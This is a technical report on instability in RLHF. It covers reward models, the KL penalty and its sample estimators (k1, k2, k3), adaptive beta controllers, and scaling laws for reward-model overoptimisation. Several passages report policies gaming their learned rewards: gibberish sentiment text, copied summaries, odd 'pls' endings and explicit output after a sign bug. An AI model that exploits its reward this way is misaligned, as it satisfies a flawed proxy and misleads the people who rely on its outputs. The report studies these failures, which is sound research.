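# Instability in reinforcement learning from human feedback: reward-model errors and the approximated KL penalty

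## How RLHF works and the ways its training fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. It suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge. For example, most people can pick the better of two replies, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful one. Researchers first applied RLHF to control problems, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats it as one part of post-training, the work that developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus.

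In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. In RLHF, the action is a whole written response, and the reward comes from a second network trained to predict human preferences. Because its predictions are imperfect, developers add a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. In practice, they only approximate this penalty, and much of the instability of RLHF starts with errors in either the predicted reward or the approximated penalty.

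### From human comparisons to a reward

OpenAI set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind its InstructGPT models. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, hired labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference policy, π_ref. Next, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields a preference for every pair of responses in it, so a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs.

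A reward model turns these preferences into a number. OpenAI took a fine-tuned model, removed the final layer that predicts words, and trained the network to output one score, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the chance that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

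P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Minimising this loss over the whole dataset raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones, most strongly where the model had the order wrong. But the labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The loss also depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), notes that comparisons therefore cannot fix the absolute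 level of the reward. OpenAI set that level by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

Coverage is a more serious problem. Most of OpenAI's comparisons were between responses from its supervised models, so the reward model was trained on few responses like those a policy writes after long training against it. In this report, reward shift means the gap between the responses a reward model was trained on and those the policy now produces. The reward model's score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is how people would judge that response if asked.

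### The objective and its exact solution

The last step trains the policy, written π, which is the language model itself. It starts as a copy of the supervised model, writes responses to fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels) and receives scores from the reward model. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where E is an average over responses that the policy writes. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

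KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), summed over every possible response y

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference policy assign the same probabilities to every response, and positive otherwise. The penalty uses the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own responses; the forward KL would average over the reference policy's responses. Reverse KL heavily penalizes text that the policy writes often and the reference policy would almost never write.

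The objective has an exact maximum. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states it for a penalty measured from the model that generated the training samples, but the algebra holds for any reference that gives every response some probability:

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π⋆, the objective is β log Z − β · KL(π, π⋆). The KL is never negative and is zero when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ maximizes the objective. π⋆ multiplies each response's probability under the old policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. A constant added to all the rewards cancels against Z, so the missing absolute level doesn't affect the best policy.

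β sets how steep the reweighting is. A very large β leaves the policy at the reference, and a β close to zero puts nearly all the probability on whatever scores highest. In between, the dependence is sharper than one might guess. Take a nonsense response that the reference policy would write once in a million tries, and suppose the reward model wrongly scores it 2 points above everything else. With β = 0.2 the factor is e^10, about 22,000, and the optimal policy writes the nonsense about 2% of the time. With β = 0.1 the factor is e^20, and the optimal policy writes it 99.8% of the time.

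### Why the KL needs sampling

Nobody can compute the KL of whole responses from its definition, because the sum runs over every possible sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of just 100 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences. Nobody can compute Z for the same reason, so the formula for π⋆ is not enough to obtain the policy.

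Language models do have a structure that helps. They write one token at a time, so the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities and its logarithm is a sum. The log-ratio of a response, log π(y) − log π_ref(y), is then the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, and the KL splits in the same way:

KL(π, π_ref) = E[Σₜ KLₜ]

Here KLₜ compares the two models' distributions for the next token, given the prompt and the text so far. Each KLₜ is a sum over the vocabulary, which a computer can calculate exactly. The outer average still runs over all the texts the policy might write, so an implementation has to estimate it from a sample of them, which may not be typical.

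Most implementations simplify further and keep only the log-ratio of the token the policy drew. Lambert describes generating a response, running both models over it, and subtracting the reference's log-probabilities from the policy's. The resulting estimate is right on average but noisy for any single sample. If the policy gave the drawn token a probability of 0.4 and the reference gave it 0.5, the log-ratio is −0.22, although the true divergence cannot be negative. The plain log-ratio, called k1, is the simplest of three common sample estimates; the other two are k2 and k3.

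### How the policy learns

Drawing a token is a discrete choice, so a trainer cannot differentiate the reward straight through a sampled response. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity from calculus, ∇π = π∇log π, which turns the gradient of an average reward into an average that samples can estimate:

∇E[R] = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y)]

The term ∇log π(y) is called the score function, which is unrelated to the reward model's scores. It gives the direction to move the model's parameters to make response y more likely. The update moves the parameters in this direction in proportion to the reward R, so high-reward responses become more common.

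With few samples this gradient is very noisy. The standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a number, called a baseline, from the reward. This can help considerably, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the response, because probabilities sum to one and the score function therefore averages to zero. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures roughly how much better a response did than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a value network, another large model that predicts the reward still to come at each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

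Generating text is slow, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, and PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote it. Large ratios can produce destructively large updates. PPO therefore maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and clip holds the ratio within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, a good token that started at a probability of 0.10 gets no further push once it passes 0.12. It is easy to mistake this for the KL penalty. The clip compares the policy with itself a few steps ago, and hundreds of small permitted steps can add up to a long journey; only the KL term measures the distance from the reference policy.

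Training on samples from the current policy is on-policy, and training on samples from an older or different one is off-policy. The distinction is less clear in large systems. Zhang describes setups in which many machines keep generating text with old checkpoints while the trainer updates the policy, and in which the generation software assigns slightly different probabilities from the training software even when their parameters are identical. Clipping the ratios also limits the size of the update in these setups, but it biases the gradient.

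### Four troubles that share a name

Liu and colleagues warn that maximising an imperfect learned reward with no penalty can lead to "unstable training and undesirable behavior", which are different problems. There are three separate questions to ask about a run: whether it goes smoothly, whether it is optimising the objective written above, and whether that objective tracks what people want. A yes to one is little evidence for a yes to the others. Researchers use "instability" to mean at least four things.

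The most literal form of instability is collapse, in which gradients blow up or performance drops suddenly and does not recover. Even collapse can be hard to identify from a report. Lambert quotes a passage in which the team behind Olmo 3, an open model, says it lost at least a day of a roughly five-day reinforcement learning run to "stability issues" and blames an unstable computing cluster for other delays. The "stability issues" could be diverging gradients or crashed machines.

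During overoptimisation, the proxy reward monitored during training keeps rising, often very smoothly, while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting because the policy gets better at raising the reward model's score rather than memorising its training prompts. It may, for instance, write long, confident answers that help nobody, or use rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

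The KL can also become unstable, either climbing with no sign of levelling off or swinging up and down. Practitioners watch this number closely, and Lambert notes that a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

Results can also change with the random seed or a single line of code. GRPO, for example, usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it; if four in eight are correct, each correct response gets 1 with the division and 0.5 without it. The division thus shifts weight towards prompts whose responses are mostly right or mostly wrong, and a reader can't tell from the algorithm's name whether it was used. Lambert advises running several seeds of the best settings, and warns against confusing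 this variation with noise in the tests. In the Olmo 3 project, repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but 1.48 on GPQA, a science benchmark, so a one-point gain on GPQA may be noise.

If the reward model returned the true reward for every response, including gibberish, or if we could compute the KL and its gradient exactly, we could work out from the definitions and algebra what could still go wrong, but not how often it would.

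| Trouble | Possible with a perfect reward model? | Possible with an exact KL? |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse or diverging gradients | Yes | Yes |
| Overoptimisation | No | Yes |
| KL that runs away or oscillates | Yes | Yes, but with a ceiling while the policy still beats the reference |
| Dependence on seed or code | Yes | Yes |

Overoptimisation is the only one of these failures that a perfect reward model rules out, because a proxy that equals the true reward cannot rise while the true reward falls. An exact KL penalty does not rule it out. The one-in-a-million nonsense response above came to dominate the policy's output even though the KL was exact and the optimisation was flawless, because the penalty depends on how unusual a response is, not on whether its reward is correct.

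Training can collapse even when the reward model is flawless and the KL penalty is computed exactly. Noisy gradients, stale samples, or a value network that lags behind the policy can each ruin a run. Random seeds and coding choices matter for similar reasons, since training still relies on a finite number of samples, and those samples can be averaged in different ways.

The reference policy has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that beats it on the full objective must have gained more in reward than it lost to the penalty. If rewards span 10 points and β is 0.05, the KL of such a policy cannot exceed 10 / 0.05 = 200 nats (units based on natural logarithms). This limit is generous, since it allows responses that are typically e^200 times more likely than under the reference. A KL above it means that the policy has become worse than its own starting point on the stated objective, so the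 fault lies in the optimiser or in the code meant to apply the penalty. Swings below the limit can simply result from a step size that overshoots the optimum, after which the penalty pulls the policy back.

RLHF replaces human judgement with a reward model fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and it replaces the KL divergence with an average over a few sampled responses, often clipped. Training uses the gradient of that average as well as its value, and an accurate value does not guarantee a correct gradient. The two approximations also depend on each other. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model was trained. If the penalty fails to constrain the policy, the policy can move towards responses where the reward model's training data is thinnest.

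## 2017 to 2020: the KL penalty enters the reward and is estimated from samples

The KL penalty in RLHF comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises a reward while staying close to a policy it already has. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, which they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2017, applied the idea to small recurrent networks that write melodies one note at a time. They trained a network on 30,000 songs and kept a frozen copy, p. Then they trained the network further with reinforcement learning on hand-written rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. In the KL-control version of the objective, each note earns

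(rule reward) / c + log p(note) − log π(note)

Multiplying by c gives the rule reward minus c times the log-ratio, so c has the same role as β. The last term, −log π, keeps the policy random. Jaques and colleagues also tried a version with log p but not −log π, in which the optimal policy always plays the highest-valued note.

In the original network's output, 63.3% of notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. Reinforcement learning cut that almost to zero. In a comparison run that used only the music rules, the average log-probability of a note under the frozen network fell to −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, or one in 38. The network had 38 actions to choose from, so it gave the policy's notes about the same probability as a uniformly random choice would.

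The same paper contains an early case of a policy gaming its reward. In a second experiment, the network wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the reward favoured valid, drug-like ones. The network could score well by writing "N" repeatedly or a long chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers added penalties for both. The final model still tended to write simple, carbon-heavy molecules. The share of valid strings rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. A KL penalty gives little protection against an exploit that is already probable under the reference policy, and carbon was very probable under the original network.

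### The penalised reward for GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty together with a large pretrained language model and a reward model learned from people. They used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, asked labellers to pick the best of four responses, and trained the policy with PPO on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

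Each response sampled from the policy therefore gives one sample of the KL penalty. The paper gives the log-ratio for the whole response, but a trainer can also split it into per-token terms that add up to the same total. PPO then treats R as a plain number. Later papers described this placement as KL in the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy producing text for which the reward model was still valid. In their style tasks, the policy continued a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vivid manner. Labellers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

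In one experiment without the KL penalty, a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced human labels. The policy wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" whatever the prompt. The classifier gave such text an average score of 8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness, which doesn't use a reference policy, produced different gibberish with about the same score.

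The classifier also let them check whether PPO was reaching the optimum. They drew many continuations from the reference policy and reweighted them by exp(r/β), which approximates the exact optimum π⋆ when the KL is small. After 2 million episodes, the length of their main experiments, the policies had clearly less reward than that optimum at the same KL, so a run could go smoothly and still end well short of the optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap.

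### A controller for β

Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed a target KL and let β move:

eₜ = clip((KLₜ − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ · (1 + K_β · eₜ), with K_β = 0.1

The target was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. With a target of 10, a measured KL of 11 gives an error of 0.1 and raises β by 1%. A KL of 12 and a KL of 50 both raise β by 2%, because the clip caps the error at 0.2.

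The paper does not discuss how this rule behaves over time, but we can calculate it. At 2% per update, β takes 35 updates to double and 116 to grow tenfold. If the controller acts once per batch, a sentiment run has about 1,950 updates, so β can eventually reach almost any value required. But the controller is too slow to stop a sudden rise in KL. If the policy finds an exploit and the KL triples within ten batches, β rises by at most 22% over those batches.

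The rule can also overshoot, because β accumulates all past corrections. If the KL stays well above the target for 50 updates, β grows by a factor of 2.7. When the KL returns to the target, the error is zero, so the rule leaves β at its raised value. The policy is still adjusting to the heavier penalty, so the KL continues to fall below the target, and β decreases by at most 2% per update.

A simple model shows when this turns into repeated swings. Let k be the relative error in the KL. Assume that 1% more β eventually lowers the KL by g%, and that the policy takes about τ updates to adjust. Near the target,

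τk″ + k′ + 0.1·g·k = 0

which is the equation of a damped spring. It oscillates whenever τg exceeds 2.5. For a policy close to the reference, the optimal KL is roughly Var(r)/(2β²), where r is here the reward, so g is about 2 and any adjustment time above 1.25 updates will produce some swinging. With τ = 20, one swing lasts about 65 updates and each is about a fifth the size of the last. These oscillations die out in the model; in a real run, noise in the measured KL can keep starting new ones. The clip helps here, since one freak batch moves β by no more than 2%.

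Adjusting β predates the 2019 rule. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert traces it to a 2017 variant of PPO that doubled or halved β to keep the KL near a target. He notes that later work on constrained reinforcement learning used full PID controllers, which also respond to the error's accumulated sum and its rate of change. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements the 2019 rule for general use. Practice has since moved back to a small fixed β or, in many RLVR recipes, to no KL term at all. A controller makes two runs comparable by giving them the same KL, but a policy can reach 10 nats either by writing better or by exploiting the reward model's errors.

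### What went wrong in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues called their summarisation policies "smart copiers". With 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. However, they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text, a baseline that requires no training, to the policy's summaries.

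The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and a labeller can check a summary quickly by looking for them. The authors judged 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, against 19 of 30 from a supervised model. They also admitted that the quality the labellers measured did not match the quality they wanted. Because the labels favoured copying, even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have rewarded it.

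The team was already worried about reward shift. To limit it, they sent fresh samples from the policy to labellers during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. For about two-thirds of the texts, labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those produced using a reward model trained only on the original GPT-2's output. Retraining made no difference in the style tasks. Collecting labels during training also made the system fragile, because a bug in any part broke the whole process, and the team often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had finished. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead.

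Some results were noisy. The summariser trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts, and the paper attributes one descriptiveness policy's poor performance to randomness in training.

A bug introduced while reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole modified reward would normally reward the policy for drifting from the reference model and produce gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two reversals cancelled for that term. The policy was in effect maximising −r − β · log(π/π_ref), so it still had to write natural language while seeking low ratings. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had ended.

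The optimiser worked in that run, and the KL penalty kept the output fluent, but the content was as bad as possible. The run was therefore not unstable in the ordinary sense. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller halt training, much as Toyota's workers can stop an assembly line by pulling a cord.

### Three estimates from one sample

Both the penalty and the controller depend on a KL estimated from samples. In March 2020 John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, published *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short note on how to estimate it well. It covers the case found in RLHF, where a program can compute the probability of any sample under both distributions but not the sum over all possibilities. Schulman adds that storing only one log-probability per sample also simplifies the code, which he considers reasonable when the KL serves only as a diagnostic.

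Write r = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sample y from the policy. From here on, r is this ratio and has nothing to do with the reward. The estimates are

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the plain log-ratio, right on average but noisy and often negative. k2 is never negative, and each sample shows how far apart the two probabilities are, whichever is larger. Its average is slightly wrong.

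Schulman explains why the error is often small. Both quantities have the form E[f(r)], with f(r) = −log r for the KL and f(r) = (log r)²/2 for k2. When the two distributions nearly coincide, r stays close to 1, and to second order only the curvature of f at that point matters. The curvature is 1 for both. (He calls k2's average an f-divergence, which requires a convex f; (log r)²/2 is convex only up to r = e, but the argument near r = 1 does not need more.)

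k3 removes the bias with a control variate, a quantity whose average is known and whose random errors tend to offset those of the estimate. Here that quantity is r − 1. Its average under the policy is Σ π · (π_ref/π) − 1 = Σ π_ref − 1 = 0, so for any number λ

−log r + λ(r − 1)

still has the right average. The best λ depends on the two distributions and is hard to calculate. Schulman chose λ = 1 for a different reason: log r is never greater than r − 1, so the result cannot be negative.

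For example, if the vocabulary has two tokens, the policy is π = (0.5, 0.5) and the reference is π_ref = (0.9, 0.1), then the exact KL is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511.

| Estimate | If the policy draws token 1 (r = 1.8) | If it draws token 2 (r = 0.2) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 | 1.10 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 | 0.56 |
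| k3 | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 | 0.30 |

k2 is 44% too high on average. k3 is right on average and has little more than a quarter of k1's spread. The ideal λ would be 1.37, which gives 0.511 for either token and no spread at all, but finding it requires knowing the KL already.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with equal variance. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2's bias was only 0.2%. When the true KL was 0.5, k2 was 25% too high on average, and the standard deviation was 2 times the true KL for k1 and 1.7 times for k3. The advantage of k3 over k1 was therefore smaller when the distributions were further apart. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2.

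### When k3 fails

k3 can become very large because its term r has no upper limit. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5. If the policy samples that token, r is 500. The log-ratio is only −6.2, but k3 is 500 − 1 − 6.2, or about 493.

If the only other token has probability 0.999 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, the exact KL is 0.685. k3 is 0.193 on this common token and 493 on the rare one, which is drawn once in a thousand samples on average. Although k3 is unbiased, a batch of 100 draws misses the rare token about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.193, less than a third of the true value. If the rare token appears once, the estimate is about 5. The standard deviation of a single k3 sample is 15.6, compared with 0.22 for k1.

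Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, derived the covariance that settles when this happens. It implies

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(r) − 2 · [KL(π, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π)]

k3 is therefore less noisy than k1 only while the variance of r stays below twice the sum of the reverse and forward KLs. For Schulman's bell curves the two are level at a KL of about 0.63, not far beyond his second test. At 10 nats, the target in the sentiment runs of 2019, k1 would have a standard deviation of 4.5 and k3 one of about 22,000.

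Language models are not normal distributions, but the calculation shows why it matters whether code applies k3 to a whole response or to each token. Ratios multiply along a response, so a modest difference at every token becomes an enormous r. Ten nats over the 24 tokens of a sentiment continuation is only about 0.4 nats per token. Summing k3 token by token is also unbiased and usually much safer, although a single token that the policy has learned to avoid can still distort the estimate. The per-token estimate is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the policy it scores, according to PyTorch's documentation of a k3 function. On other tokens, the result is still non-negative but doesn't estimate the KL in either direction.

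### Using the whole next-token distribution

k1, k2 and k3 use only the probabilities of the token that the policy drew. Amini and colleagues instead calculate KLₜ, the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, at each position in a sampled response, and then add up the positions:

estimate = Σₜ KLₜ

Statisticians call this technique Rao-Blackwellisation. It replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already fixed, which here means averaging over the next token given the text so far. In the two-token example, the estimate is always 0.511. Each term is an exact KL, so the sum is never negative.

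Amini and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and that its variance is never greater than k1's, provided both variances are finite. Averaging over the next token removes the noise from sampling that token. The remaining variation comes from differences among the texts sampled from the policy.

They tested it on a GPT-2 model that they had trained to write positive film reviews, with 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. The KL from the original model was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, k1 had a standard deviation of 0.16 and the new estimate 0.11. The new estimate therefore had about half the variance, roughly the same reduction as doubling the number of samples. Fitting the best λ for the control variate brought no visible gain over k1.

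k3, applied to whole responses, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The authors put the bias down to numerical instability in computing r, and traced the largest values to negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily and the trained one almost never did. That is the 0.001 token again, at the scale of a whole review. An average that misses most of these reviews would come out too low even with perfect arithmetic.

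Amini and colleagues describe the method as free of extra computational overhead. It does add little computing time, because the network's last layer already does work proportional to the vocabulary size at every position, and one more sum over the vocabulary is small by comparison. But it can take much more memory. For a batch of 512 summaries of 75 tokens, the size Ziegler and colleagues used, k1 needs 38,400 log-probabilities per model. Keeping the full distributions over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes about 1.9 billion numbers per model, or 7.7 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, unless the code processes the batch in pieces. Schulman had already given the convenience of storing only the sampled tokens' log-probabilities as a reason to estimate the KL from samples.

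The benefit looked larger in training than one would expect from the variance figures. Over five runs per method, models trained with k1 varied widely in both reward and KL, while those trained with the new method reached high reward at a reasonable KL every time. The researchers then trained 18 models per method with β between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on reward and KL together, 76% were trained with the new method. These results come only from GPT-2 on one easy task, and the new method needed a second derivation, for the gradient.

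Schulman's note discusses whether an estimate of the KL is right on average and how much it varies, but not what happens when a program differentiates the estimate. Zhang (2025) points out in *Re-understanding KL Approximation from an RL-for-LLM Lens* that Schulman was writing about probability distributions in general, not the training of language models. In training, the samples come from the policy, so changing its parameters changes both which samples appear and the value computed on each. The policy-gradient identity accounts for both effects when k1 is in the reward, as in 2019, but differentiating k1, k2 or k3 directly misses the change in which samples appear.

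## 2020 to 2022: the cost of optimising a flawed reward model is measured

Schulman's note showed how to measure a policy's drift from the reference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used human labellers to test how far a policy can drift before people start to dislike what it writes.

They trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. To avoid the mismatched labels of 2019, they collected comparisons in large batches and kept in close touch with the labellers, who now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. The final policies, trained with β = 0.05, performed well after drifting 14 to 18 nats from the reference. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times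 its size.

The team also optimised policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using a range of values of β. In the runs they list, β = 0.10 gave a KL of 3.8 nats and β = 0.05 gave 19.0. Halving β multiplied the KL by five, slightly more than the factor of four that the small-KL approximation predicts. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased, labellers' ratings fell further behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model was anti-correlated with human preferences.

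One policy reached a KL of 250 nats and wrote in a peculiar style. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" All eight samples in the paper contain the misspelt phrase "negatively effecting" and end with some variant of "pls", though they still convey the rough gist of the posts. The "pls" endings may come from a bias the team found in a reward model of the same size. When they added "What should I do?" to good summaries of stories whose writers weren't asking for advice, the reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three.

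This is hard to detect from simple agreement rates. The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 69.7% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised model, but on only 62.3% when the summaries came from the final policy. However, agreement between labellers also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%, so the policy's summaries may just have been harder to tell apart. At 14 nats, the reward model still predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

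### Best-of-n sampling and the distance d

Training a separate policy for every level of optimisation takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling, which takes less. This method draws n responses from the supervised model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It needs no policy training, and its KL has a simple formula.

Rank all possible responses by score, and let u be the probability that a fresh response from the reference policy would rank lower than a given one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1), which is therefore also the ratio π/π_ref. If no responses tie, averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the best-of-n policy gives

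KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

since E[log u] is −1/n. Best-of-64 has a KL of 3.2 nats, and best-of-60,000 has only 10. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) recommends best-of-n for studying Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The post treats the true objective's average as the measure of success and the KL as the measure of how much optimisation has taken place.

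In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL in their PPO runs at Anthropic. This makes √KL a convenient scale for plotting such results. They explain the relationship with a series expansion. The KL is at its minimum, zero, when the policy equals its starting point, so a small change of size δ raises it in proportion to δ². Nobody had optimised the starting policy for reward, so reward changes in proportion to δ. The increase in reward is therefore proportional to √KL, as long as the changes stay small.

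### A gold reward model in place of people

Fitting a curve to overoptimisation takes far more human labels than researchers can usually afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Because the gold model could score every policy at almost no cost, they could track the proxy reward and the "true" reward side by side.

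With d = √KL(π, π_ref), and gold scores measured from the initial policy's average, two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, the fitted constant α describes the gain from optimisation, and the fitted constant β describes the loss that eventually exceeds it. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty, which was zero in these PPO runs.

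The location of the peak follows by differentiation. For best-of-n it is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For PPO the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain reaches zero at e times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL. The fraction of the peak gain that remains depends only on how far past the peak the policy has gone:

| KL, as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Best-of-n | PPO |
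|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 9 | −300% | −30% |

Both curves are flat near the top, so stopping at twice the ideal KL loses less than a fifth of the gain. Far beyond the peak, the policy is worse than the initial policy.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, which risks overfitting. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small values of d. The finite-slope alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another constant. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the PPO formula also fits methods that train no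 separate reward model.

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, as Stiennon and colleagues had also found. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, such as a shift between two equally good phrasings, and these changes still add to the KL. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much two methods have optimised. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a somewhat higher gold peak.

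### Larger reward models and more data

For best-of-n, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For PPO, one value of α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. This fit suggests that a larger reward model delays the decline in PPO but doesn't speed up the early gains.

The delay can be large because β appears in an exponent. If α/β is 3, a value chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at a KL of 55 nats. Lowering β by 10% moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the best attainable gold score by 26%.

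Increasing the policy's size made less difference. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy did not appear to exploit the reward model's errors sooner, as one might have expected, but two sizes are not much evidence.

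More comparisons produced better gold scores and less overoptimisation, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference: validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, close to the 0.693 that guessing gives. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above the threshold, α and β did not follow a clear trend as the data grew.

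Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed a law for the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

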